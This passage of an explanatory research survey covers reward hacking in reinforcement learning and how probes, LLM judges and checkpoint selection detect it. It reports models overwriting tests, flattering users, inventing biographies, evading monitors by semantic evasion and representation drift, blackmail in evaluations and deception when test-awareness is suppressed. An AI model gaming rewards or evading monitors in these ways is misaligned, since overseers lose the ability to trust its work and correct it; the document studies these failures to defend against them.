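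This penalty leaves a successful hack with a reward of 0.5, the same as an honest failure that compiles. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice at a model developer. A judge examined the code submissions that passed their tests, and those it classified as successful hacks received zero reward. Zero reward is gentler than a penalty, because a false alarm can't lower an honest response's reward below that of a failed one. But GRPO and similar algorithms still make a zero-reward rollout less likely if others in its group received more, which dropping the rollout would avoid.

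### Graded penalties, thresholded penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues applied their detectors in three ways:

- **A graded penalty** is proportional to the detector's score, so nearly every response loses some reward.
- **A thresholded penalty** takes a fixed amount from each flagged response and nothing from the others.
- **Screening** leaves flagged rollouts out of the group average and out of the reward part of the update, although the KL term still applies to them.

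They also tried penalties of half and twice the standard size, and different thresholds. To compare the penalties on one scale, they defined monitor reward dominance as

dominance = average of |penalty| / (format reward + correctness reward)

over the first 20 training steps. For example, if a penalty of 3.0 falls on 10 per cent of rollouts, the average penalty is 0.3. With an average task reward of 1.1, dominance is about 0.27. The policy has barely begun to hack in those 20 steps, so nearly all of this penalty falls on responses that aren't hacks. Dominance therefore depends mostly on the size of the penalty and the number of false alarms, and very little on how well the detector catches hacks.

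Higher dominance went with fewer hacked or degenerate runs (r = −0.65). Small penalties and detectors with low recall failed to prevent hacking, because the policy could gain reward overall by hacking without evading the detector. With probes, higher dominance also went with more representation drift (r = −0.24, negative because drift lowers the score). This correlation is weak and accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in drift. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since the one for hacking uses the share of runs that failed in each configuration, which averages out some of the noise. Still, we have better evidence that strong penalties suppress hacking than that they cause drift.

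At the strongest setting, a graded penalty at twice the standard size, the model degenerated in 40 per cent of runs, returning only incorrect responses, most of which made no attempt at the problem. A graded penalty lowers almost every reward, so a useless answer with a low probe score can receive a higher reward than an honest failure with a higher score, and training then makes useless answers more common. Across the whole study, only 12 of 670 runs degenerated. In those that degenerated under a probe, the average drift was −0.62, far larger than in ordinary penalty runs.

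Discarding samples flagged by a probe produced no representation drift. It did not prevent semantic evasion, and some policies still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding samples flagged by judges, which read only the text, had no benefit over penalising those samples.

Screening doesn't guarantee this lack of drift, since a hack that scores below the probe's threshold still earns its full reward. But screening doesn't push the policy away from flagged text, and in these runs that seems to have been enough to keep the probe accurate on the policy's activations.

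Wong and colleagues report that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to make a model shift its representations around a probe, which they present as contrary to the results of Taufeeque and colleagues. By their account, earlier studies had found this drift when the probe's score was the main part of the reward or when training differentiated through the probe. In Wong and colleagues' penalty runs, the policy first learned to hack through semantic evasion. Drift began only after hacking had become common, and averaged −0.24.

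Two observations suggest that the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused this drift. The drift was largest at the layer the probe read, smaller at a nearby layer, and absent or slightly positive elsewhere. Policies that learned to hack under screening showed no drift. The disagreement with Taufeeque and colleagues may come from differences in the models, the probes or the length of training.

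No single reward update aims at the activations, but the side effects of hundreds of updates can apparently add up to representation evasion.

### When screening lets hacking through

Hacking can spread even when screening removes every hack. Wong and colleagues screened with true labels instead of a detector, and hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. They count a response as a hack only if it overwrites the tests and doesn't contain a correct solution. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests therefore passes the filter and earns the full reward of 3.5, which reinforces overwriting tests. They recommend screening with a low threshold, so that it also removes most attempted hacks.

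*Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier post by the same researchers, reported a milder version of this problem from three runs per setting. Models trained with screening based on true labels hacked 0.9 per cent of the time, while a penalty based on the same labels kept the rate near zero. Across all detectors, hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screened runs and one penalised run. At equal detector accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised models.

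Heavy screening also shrinks the batch. In one run described in the post, a probe was eventually dropping more than half of the rollouts. The few hacks that got through then made up a larger share of the remaining samples, and hacking became the dominant behaviour.

The post favours penalties and the later paper recommends screening when using probes, but the results are compatible because penalties suppress hacks better and screening damages the probe less. A developer who will need the same probe again after training has more reason to choose screening.

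A penalty can also damage the probe without any hacking. In one run, Wong and colleagues lowered the threshold until the probe was flagging about 60 per cent of rollouts early in training. The penalty fully suppressed hacking, so every flag was a false alarm. The policy's representations still drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, and its recall on stored hacks fell from 89 to 48 per cent. The damage was not visible in the model's outputs, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have called the run a success and started the next one with a much less reliable probe.

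### Errors that a policy can learn

Wong and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a detector's errors matters by simulating detectors whose outputs were the true labels with a random share flipped. The policy can't learn to exploit these errors because nothing in a response predicts them. Simulated detectors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy matched or beat the real probe and judge at both suppressing hacks and preserving performance, even though the real detectors were at least as accurate before training.

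At 90 per cent accuracy, the break-even calculation predicts this success. A hack earns an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt with a 35 per cent chance of being correct earns about 1.25. At 70 per cent accuracy, the figures are 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so the policy should favour hacking. The 70 per cent detector still did no worse than the real ones, which suggests that the real detectors lost much of their initial accuracy once the policy began to exploit their errors.

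In *Steering RL Training*, however, a real probe did better than a simulated detector. The probe was 80 per cent accurate during training, and a penalty based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. With a simulated detector that was 90 per cent accurate, the model hacked in one of three runs. The researchers had trained the probe on hacks from the same coding environment, and their runs were half as long as those in the later paper.

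In the later paper, Wong and colleagues tested this kind of in-domain probe more thoroughly. They trained one on the outputs of three runs that had hacked, then repeated those runs from the start with the probe as a penalty. None of them hacked, and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking in runs with new seeds, but there the drift was −0.32, as large as with the original probe. A seed mainly determines the order of the training data, so even a small change brought the drift back. Developers of large models can rarely let a run fail, train a probe on it, and start the same run again.

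More capable judges were harder to evade, even though all the judges performed similarly on a fixed set of examples. Models trained against GLM 5.1, a larger judge, solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

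Policies trained against one judge also became harder for other judges to detect. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen3 235B judge fell by 43 per cent during training. On the same responses, the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 per cent. This supports the prediction that semantic evasion carries over to other detectors, and means that a held-out judge isn't necessarily an independent check. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have given a different result.

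### Easier problems and other environments

Hacking also depended on how difficult the training problems were. Wong and colleagues made two easier versions of the coding dataset by replacing some of the problems. The untrained model solved 20 per cent of the original problems, 38 per cent of the medium set and 49 per cent of the easy set. Without any detector, all ten runs hacked on the original set, but only six did on the easy set, where hacking also started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the easy runs barely changed the amount of hacking, so the easier problems had not merely delayed it.

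A likely explanation is that a group with several correct solutions has a higher average reward, which gives a hack less of an advantage. But partial credit for each test passed also raises the average, and it made little difference to how many runs ended up hacking.

Wong and colleagues then applied these findings together in the other two environments. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, used easier data, screened instead of penalising when the detector was a probe, and switched to stronger judges. In medical chat, a simple probe penalty had not reduced sycophancy. With the changes, the probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level of models trained without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points. The improved judge did about equally well. The probe's new threshold had a false-positive rate of 48 per cent on stored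 responses, so screening can discard many good answers without much loss of performance.

The changes worked less well with the biography probe, reducing hacking by only 9 points. Leaving out screening or the easier data would have given slightly better results. The probe had a recall of 68 per cent on its own dataset but only about 30 per cent on the hacks that appeared during training, so most invented biographies passed the filter. With a stronger judge and a lower threshold, hacking fell by 86.2 points. Even then, a fact-checking model could confirm only 32 per cent of the claims in the trained model's biographies, compared with 49 per cent after training without the loophole.

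Wong and colleagues reported in the abstract of their conference version that better designs cut hacking in these two environments "from 70-100% to 0%". In the November 2026 version, they claim only that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training, and that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance.

All these results come from one model with 4 billion parameters and no chain of thought. The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and could label the hacks. A larger model might find hacks that are harder to recognise, and a developer facing an unknown loophole couldn't check a detector's recall this way.

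### Keeping the flagged samples apart

Dropping a flagged rollout also discards an example of what a hack looks like. Ward and colleagues propose to train on flagged rollouts but confine what the model learns from them. They freeze the model's original weights and add two small sets of neurons to each layer. Unflagged rollouts update both sets, while flagged ones update only one, which the developer deletes after training. The reward doesn't depend on the monitor, so a hack gets the same reward whether or not the monitor detects it.

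They tested this on Qwen3-8B in an arithmetic environment where the model could tamper with the tests. A penalty eliminated the hacks that the monitor recognised, but the model learned to use other hacks in about 26 per cent of rollouts. With the new method, the model used detectable hacks in up to 38 per cent of rollouts during training, but hardly hacked at all after the deletion. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Undetectable hacks did not spread, probably because the model was already earning full reward from detectable ones.

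If every rollout becomes a hack, the method has no honest work left to reinforce. Deleting the neurons can also remove useful skills along with the hacking, and the method can fail if what those neurons learn from detected hacks doesn't carry over to undetected ones. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple programmed rules applied to the text, so we don't know how well a probe would work on the activations of a model that is learning to hack.

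## Choosing among checkpoints and training runs

A developer who leaves a detector out of training can still use it afterwards to decide which model to keep. Matt MacDermott (2025) defends this use in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, claiming that it differs in kind from training on the detector. His argument is a short probability calculation with explicit premises, so we can work out what happens when each of them fails.

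### Redrawing until a model passes

MacDermott imagines developers with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. Only one idea in ten works. The developers have a test that 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass. The test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes.

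If the developers add the test to the training loss, gradient descent can cover that short distance. Nearly every model then passes, and about 10 per cent of them are aligned, the same share as without a test. MacDermott concedes that this step is a judgement about how training behaves and can't be proved from the premises.

Now suppose the developers train without the test, discard the model if it fails, and start again with another random idea. Of every 100 models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass, so half of the passing models are aligned. Since 18 per cent of all models pass, the developers need about 5.6 runs on average (1/0.18) to get one that passes.

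Bayes' rule gives the same result:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1:9 into 1:1. Discarding a model doesn't change this ratio, because it doesn't affect how the next model responds to the test. Training on an easily circumvented test pushes the ratio towards 1, and a pass is no evidence when the ratio is 1.

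The result depends heavily on the starting figures. MacDermott works through a pessimistic case in which only 1 per cent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. The odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. He suggests that several decent tests could substitute for one very good one. With the original figures, passing two independent tests multiplies the odds by 81, to 9:1, or a 90 per cent chance that the model is aligned. Only 9 per cent of models pass both, so finding one takes about 11 runs on average.

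Independence is a strong requirement for two detectors. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, 64 per cent of the models that pass both are aligned, compared with 90 per cent if the tests are independent. Two detectors seem likely to miss some of the same models, since Wong and colleagues found that responses that got past one judge tended to get past others.

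### Training ideas that fail together

The calculation assumes that each run has a 10 per cent chance of success, whatever happened in earlier runs. A commenter on MacDermott's essay thought this unrealistic, because many of the ideas would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard.

The table shows, for three situations, the chance that the first model to pass is aligned. In the first, the ideas work or fail independently. In the second, there is a 50 per cent chance that a fifth of the ideas work and a 50 per cent chance that none do. In the third, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them work and a 90 per cent chance that none do. In all three, a single untested run has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

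| Failed runs before the first pass | Independent ideas | A fifth work or none do | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% | 0.002% |

When ideas tend to fail together, each failed run is also evidence against the remaining ideas, so a pass on the sixth attempt is weaker evidence of alignment than a pass on the first. Developers who keep redrawing until something passes end up with an aligned model 50, 35 and 10 per cent of the time in the three situations. In the third, redrawing is no better than training on the test. Developers can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand how many failures would make them abandon the whole approach.

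MacDermott answered that tests matter only if some ideas work and others don't, which he expects to be true even if alignment is easy. This addresses the case where alignment is easy, but not the case where none of the ideas work. In that case, unlimited redrawing is certain to end with a misaligned model that passed.

### Checkpoints from a single run

Training a large model eleven times is expensive, while saving extra checkpoints from one run costs almost nothing. But those checkpoints share their data, their environment and most of their training history, so they aren't independent draws from a list of ideas.

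Suppose a developer saves eight checkpoints from one run, either all aligned or all misaligned, and the test result varies at random from one to the next. A misaligned run then has a 57 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of producing at least one checkpoint that passes, and an aligned run almost always produces one. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 1.8, and a checkpoint kept because it passed has only a 16 per cent chance of being aligned.

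The same eight results would be much more informative if the developer used them together. Requiring at least five passes out of eight would raise the chance to over 99 per cent, because a misaligned run would almost never get that many by luck. This works only if the errors are random. If the test misses the kind of misalignment this run produces, all eight checkpoints pass for the same reason, and the eight results provide no more evidence than one would.

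Checkpoints from one run can also differ in behaviour. In Fel and colleagues' arithmetic game, cheating spread to every rollout within a few updates, so an early checkpoint would have cheated far less than a late one. But a developer who picks the early checkpoint gives up whatever the model would have learned later.

### Using failures to choose the next run

In MacDermott's calculation, developers respond to a failure by drawing another idea at random. He acknowledges that real developers look at earlier scores when they decide what to try next, and that they usually push the score as high as possible instead of stopping at a threshold. But he thinks much of the process is still trying things until one works, which is closer to random redrawing than to gradient descent.

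*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that a model has no direct incentive to fool a tool that developers use only for evaluation. But some optimisation pressure "will still leak in" if they use the tool to decide whether to abort a run or change its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). FAR.AI also expected that companies would be reluctant to abandon a very expensive model because of one failed check, and would more likely adjust the training process and try again. Each attempt is another chance to get past the test.

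A model trained from scratch can't learn to pass the test over repeated attempts, because its weights contain nothing from the earlier ones. The developer's choice of data and settings does carry over, as do the weights if the developer resumes from an old checkpoint. The danger therefore depends on what the developer changes after a failure.

Suppose that, after a failure, 10 per cent of the changes developers try produce an aligned model, 20 per cent produce a misaligned model that always passes, and 70 per cent produce a misaligned model that passes a tenth of the time. Of the models that pass, 25 per cent are aligned, compared with MacDermott's 50 per cent for random redrawing. If developers understand the failure well enough that 30 per cent of their changes produce an aligned model and only 5 per cent produce a misaligned model that always passes, 70 per cent of the models that pass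 are aligned. Using failures as guidance therefore tends to help when developers repair the cause of a failure, and to hurt when they vary settings until the score improves.

The process can favour evasion even if nobody intends it. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* starts from the principle that we should expect an AI system's cognitive patterns to produce behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A tendency to behave well only in recognisable tests fits this description, because developers keep the models that have it. FAR.AI adds that a model with long-term goals and an understanding of its situation might try to fool even a single final check. That would be difficult, since the model would know little about the check and couldn't rehearse it.

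### The case for training on the test anyway

A reply to MacDermott's essay accepts Bayes' rule but disputes that a developer should always keep a good test out of training. The odds that a model is aligned, given that it passes the test, are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and the training method affects both. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the prior odds by producing a larger share of aligned models. If the prior odds rise by a larger factor than the likelihood ratio falls, training on the test is the better choice.

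MacDermott's premise that the test is easy to circumvent seems to rule this out, since gradient descent would turn a failing misaligned model into a passing one. According to the reply, closeness in weight space doesn't settle whether that happens. Suppose passing the test lowers the loss by one unit. If the rest of the loss differs by ten units between failing and passing misaligned models, in either direction, the extra unit changes little. The test pushes models towards evasion mainly when the rest of the loss is nearly the same for both. Developers would need to know how this part of the loss compares between the two throughout training, because models near the end of a run may be unlike those at the beginning.

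The reply is most persuasive about tests that a strong model can fake and a weak one can't. Its deliberately crude example is asking a model whether it is aligned. A capable misaligned model would lie, so the question is useless as a final test. But a weak model might be unable to lie convincingly, and if values tend to persist once acquired, developers could use the question early on to select a well-intentioned model. They would then make it more capable through a curriculum that is easier for honest models. By the end, every model would pass and the test would provide no evidence, but more of the models would be aligned.

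Cost also favours the reply, which suggests that a company might discard only a few runs, at perhaps 10 billion dollars each, before it gave up on the approach. With MacDermott's figures, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of the first three models passes. A company that released the third model anyway in that case would have a 23 per cent chance overall of releasing an aligned model. If training on the test made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models to 40 per cent, the company would have a 40 per cent chance with its first run. Redrawing would match that only if the company were willing to do up to eight runs.

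The 40 per cent figure is invented, and the reply offers no experiment showing that training on a detector raises the share of aligned models. Experiments on narrower behaviours have had mixed results. Fel and colleagues' penalties nearly eliminated cheating in a task that offered an easy honest alternative, while most of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies learned to lie undetected when the detector's recall was too low. The reply does show that the likelihood ratio alone can't settle the question, and that a test may be more useful early in training than at the end. It also recommends trying good tests on throwaway runs to identify bad training ideas. This is a deliberate form of the search that MacDermott's calculation leaves out.

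### What reusing a test does to its score

Machine learning researchers have long faced a similar problem with test sets, the examples they hold back to measure a model's accuracy. If researchers choose the model with the lowest error on a test set, that error will underestimate the model's true error, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. The problem can get worse when earlier results influence which models the researchers build next, which is called adaptive overfitting.

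*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. The experiment used data with 10,000 attributes and randomly assigned labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the test set, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared more than 63 per cent accurate on the same test set, although the analyst had never trained on that set in the usual sense and had used it only to check which attributes to keep.

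Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each check. For a detector, a developer could divide the test prompts into an open set and a locked set and proceed as follows:

1. For each new model, the program calculates how often the detector flags it on the open set and on the locked set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the rate on the open set.
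3. If they differ by more, it returns the rate on the locked set with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

When a model's rates on the open and locked sets agree, the developer learns only that they agree. If few models overfit the open set, the number that the developer can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the locked set.

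Dwork and colleagues also proved a guarantee for any procedure that reveals few bits about the test prompts. Suppose that any model chosen in advance would have a probability β of passing by luck in the choice of prompts. If a developer chooses a model after receiving k bits of feedback from those prompts, the probability is at most 2ᵏ·β, so three earlier pass-or-fail results can multiply it by at most eight. That limit is only 0.8 per cent if β is 0.1 per cent, but it is 80 per cent if β is 10 per cent. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends the simpler precaution of keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use.

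### Why image classifiers held up

Researchers have reused famous test sets for years with less damage than this theory allows. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Accuracy was 4 to 10 per cent lower on the new images for a broad range of models. The most recent models lost less accuracy than older ones, though they should have lost the most if researchers had been tuning their models to the old test set.

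*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the test to ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Accuracy fell again, probably because the new images were slightly harder, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same, and each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, also found little overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by these findings.

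Other kinds of selection are more harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found overtuning, its term for tuning too closely to the validation score, in about 40 per cent of hyperparameter searches. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated companies that privately test several models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and publish only the best. Testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. Some of this gain could be real, since the simulated variants differed in skill, but the leaderboard wouldn't show how much.

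MacDermott cites the good record of validation sets in support of his view. The replication studies concern errors that arise when the developer tests too few prompts, so that record supports him only on those errors. A detector's score can also be wrong because the detector has a blind spot. If a probe misses commented hacks, it will miss them on new prompts as well, and Thresholdout would show that the open and locked sets agree.

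Even for the first kind, detectors are more vulnerable than image classifiers. Image test sets usually contain at least 10,000 examples, but a developer may have far fewer realistic tests for deception. Theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* also suggests that it is harder to overfit a test set by reusing it when there are many classes, and a detector usually has only two.

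### The best of eight checkpoints

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on how much selection can distort a score. Suppose a developer measures several models, and each measurement has random errors with standard deviation σ. After choosing one model, the developer reports its measured score. The average difference between that score and the model's true score is at most

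bias ≤ σ√(2I)

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the measured scores. It is zero if the developer chooses without regard to the scores and largest if the errors alone determine the choice.

If eight checkpoints have the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors, each is equally likely to look best, so I = ln 8, or 2.08 nats (the three bits of the earlier count). The bound is σ√(2 × 2.08) = 2.04σ, while the actual average error of the checkpoint that looks best is 1.42σ. For example, if the probe would flag 5 per cent of each checkpoint's responses in the long run and the developer tests each checkpoint on 400 prompts, σ is about 1.1 percentage points. The checkpoint with the fewest flags will on average show a rate of about 3.4 per cent, although it is no better than the rest. With 40,000 prompts per checkpoint, it would show about 4.8 per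 cent.

This example is close to a worst case, because the choice depends entirely on noise. If the true scores also vary, with the same standard deviation σ, the checkpoint with the highest measured score is about 1.0σ better than average, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.0σ. Russo and Zou show more generally that the bias shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, since random errors then have less influence on the choice. Testing all checkpoints on the same prompts also reduces the bias by correlating their errors. A correlation of 0.75 halves the original inflation of 1.42σ.

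Developers can reduce the bias further by choosing at random among the checkpoints with the best scores. If they choose from the top four of the eight equal checkpoints, the bound falls to 1.18σ and the actual inflation to 0.73σ, but they will sometimes pass over a checkpoint that really is better. They can also remove the bias by choosing with one set of prompts and reporting the score on another. Choosing checkpoints by coding accuracy also leaves the probe's score unbiased if the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, so a detector that had no part in the choice can still give an unbiased estimate of how often it would flag the chosen model.

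None of these corrections accounts for representation drift. Suppose that all eight checkpoints hack in 10 per cent of their responses, but because of drift the probe's recall is 90 per cent on some checkpoints and 50 per cent on others. Leaving false positives aside, the probe flags 9 per cent of responses from the first group and 5 per cent from the second, so the developer keeps a checkpoint on which the probe misses half the hacks. Testing on more prompts makes this mistake more likely. To detect the problem, the developer could run each checkpoint over a stored collection of known hacks and compare the probe's recall, as Wong and colleagues did with trained policies.

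### Decisions at Anthropic

The clearest public dispute about choosing checkpoints by their test results concerns Claude Opus 4, which the AI company Anthropic released in May 2025. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read its system card (the report that accompanies a release) as saying that Anthropic repeatedly ran the same evaluations on snapshots of the model, used the results to guide training, and stopped when the model passed enough of them. This process guarantees that any released model passes most of the tests, so passing is no longer clear evidence of alignment. A model that had learned to behave well only in the tested cases would pass, and so would a deceptive model that recognised the tests. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was deceptive in this way, but said that little of that doubt came from evidence in the system card.

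One of the assessment's co-authors replied that this was a poor description of the process. The team had relied mostly on adaptive methods, such as automated searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and had not iterated very hard against the results. When tests showed that the model would resort to blackmail, the team made only general efforts to improve the model's character. The team didn't understand the cause, and considered training on examples like those in the test too narrow a fix. The co-author conceded that adaptive testing only postpones the problem, because developers could also iterate until their best searches no longer find anything. The assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. In the co-author's view, the case for safety rested mainly on the model's limited capabilities.

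Like these tests, another episode in the same system card concerned behaviour. According to *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Anthropic found that some versions often complied with system prompts that asked for harmful behaviour. While investigating, it discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. It didn't think this was the sole cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to its training to reduce the behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had assessed an early snapshot, so its findings may not apply to the released version.

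Documented cases of a laboratory choosing or rejecting a checkpoint on white-box evidence, meaning evidence from the model's internals, are harder to find. Developers have little reason to publicise discarded models, so such decisions may well have gone unreported. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes similar methods, including a comparison of internal representations during training and experiments that inhibit the model's representations of being in an evaluation. The inhibition experiments are directly relevant to nostalgebraist's deceptive model because they can show whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test.

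In 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributes this to the model's large increase in capabilities. By one account, white-box evidence raised a concern about Claude Opus 4.7 later that spring. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier generation. Anthropic reportedly called the result moderately concerning and released the model. MacDermott's calculation applies only if developers discard every model that fails, so they would have to decide before the test which white-box result counts as a failure.

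## Filtering the data and repairing the environment

Data filtering and environment repair both change what a model learns from instead of how it learns. In filtering, developers remove the examples that the detector flags. In repair, they use a flag to decide where to look, then remove a cause they can confirm without the detector.

In the coding environment, a developer could filter a stored set of solutions by deleting every one the probe flags. Hacks the probe misses stay in the set, and each false alarm removes a good example. To repair the environment, the developer reads a flagged solution, sees that it redefines run_tests(), and moves the real tests to a separate process that submitted code can't change. A wrong solution that compiles then earns only 0.5, whatever it does to run_tests(). Commented hacks also stop working, even if the probe has never caught one, because they rely on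 the same flaw. A false alarm takes only the time the developer needs to read a harmless solution.

### Fixed data and fresh rollouts

Under screening, a style of hack that the detector misses can spread because the policy keeps generating new data. The number of missed hacks in a fixed dataset stays the same, however many times the model trains on it.

Filtering before training has two more advantages. The detector runs on the activations of a model that this training hasn't yet changed, so representation drift can't distort its results. It also runs only once on each example, so the developer can use a slower and more accurate detector than would be practical for scoring every rollout.

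The model can still learn whatever the remaining hacks have in common, such as a comment that explains away the fake tests, so developers need to check the finished model with a held-out detector.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

A filter needs a detector for a particular problem, but developers often don't know what problems a dataset contains. Goodfire's *Anatomy of Post-Training* tries to identify them before training. It uses Dolci, an open dataset for preference training in which each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's shorter account of the same work, gives Dolci's size as about 260,000 pairs.

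The main version of the method works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder reads both responses in every pair. The program groups features that tend to be active together, and each group stands for a concept, such as religious practice or refusal.
2. The program sorts the pairs into clusters by the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response won.
3. Within each cluster, it measures how much more often a concept appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones.
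4. It subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset, since chosen responses may activate more features everywhere simply because they are longer.
5. It splits the data in half and keeps only the results that point the same way in both halves.

For example, suppose that among pairs about weapons, refusals appear in 20 per cent of the chosen responses and 50 per cent of the rejected ones, while in the rest of the data they are equally common in both. The difference is −30 percentage points, so the method predicts that training will make the model refuse less often when the topic is weapons.

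The researchers tested such predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO and comparing its responses before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed ones (an R² of 0.9). Another version of the method, which starts from clusters of similar prompts and predicts how the responses to each cluster will change, reached an R² of only 0.58. The researchers note that these clusters often make up about 0.1 per cent of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

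The R² of 0.9 covers only changes for which the autoencoder has features, because the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. The method could therefore predict less than 90 per cent of what a model will learn. The test prompts also came from Dolci, and the model might change differently on other prompts.

Dolci contains pairs in which the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses. After training, the model complied with harmful requests more often on standard safety benchmarks, which don't depend on the autoencoder, and this confirmed one of the predictions. The method also found pairs that taught the model to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions, to add links (nearly all of them invented) to answers on sensitive topics, and to recognise which benchmark a question came from.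 One cluster consisted of fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond, and, as Goodfire argues, nobody would have thought to write a test for that.

### Four ways to stop a model learning a concept

Once developers know which concept they want to keep out, they can do more than delete data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* treats four interventions as ways of explaining the concept away, so that the model doesn't have to learn it in order to fit the preferences:

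- Filtering removes the pairs, or only the tokens, in which the concept accounts for the preference.
- Reward shaping subtracts a detector's score for the concept from the reward that the preferences imply.
- Steering adds the concept to the activations during training, as preventative steering does.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The model can attribute the behaviour to that instruction, which developers leave out after training.

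We can compare filtering and reward shaping by how hard a single pair pushes on the weights. In DPO this push is proportional to

1/(1 + eᵐ)

where m measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response than the original model did. At the start m is zero and the push is 0.5. Reward shaping replaces m with m + λΔs, where Δs is the concept's score in the chosen response minus its score in the rejected one. If λΔs is 2, because the concept appears mainly in the chosen response, the push falls to 0.12. If it is −2, the push rises to 0.88. A filter can only leave the push at 0.5 or set it to zero. Reward shaping can thus make a model learn more of a behaviour than the data alone would teach, while filtering can only stop a lesson.

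The researchers saw this difference when they tried to restore refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, and the researchers dropped it from this comparison. *Predictive Data Debugging* attributes the outcome to training on a "debugged dataset", but in its experiments the outcome depended more on changing the reward than on removing data. Goodfire is building these methods into a commercial platform, so an independent replication would be valuable.

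The ranking was different for unwanted traits. In one experiment the researchers rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts, in both the preference data and the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a fondness for goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a general set of test questions. All four interventions could reduce such traits, but filtering out tokens was less reliable when a trait was spread over a whole response, as cheerfulness is, than when a few tokens were enough to identify it, as with goblins.

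Filtering worked better on formatting, which is easy to locate. Token filtering and reward shaping were the most successful at reducing bold type, emojis, tables and similar formatting, with little loss of accuracy on other tasks. But a filter based on a linear probe for one kind of formatting also reduced the others, apparently because the probe had learned to recognise formatted text in general. Filters based on autoencoder features were more selective and removed less, perhaps because a concept such as bold type is split across several features and the filter used only some of them.

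The behaviours tied to particular prompts were the hardest to prevent. The best intervention for each one reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links, and even these remained more common than before preference training. For the fan fiction, the researchers used a text search to delete the matching preference pairs, but training still made the model more willing to write it. They found a much larger cluster of the same material in the supervised fine-tuning data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned the behaviour from that data, which the filter didn't cover, and that other preference pairs, such as those that reward fan fiction in general, then strengthened it.

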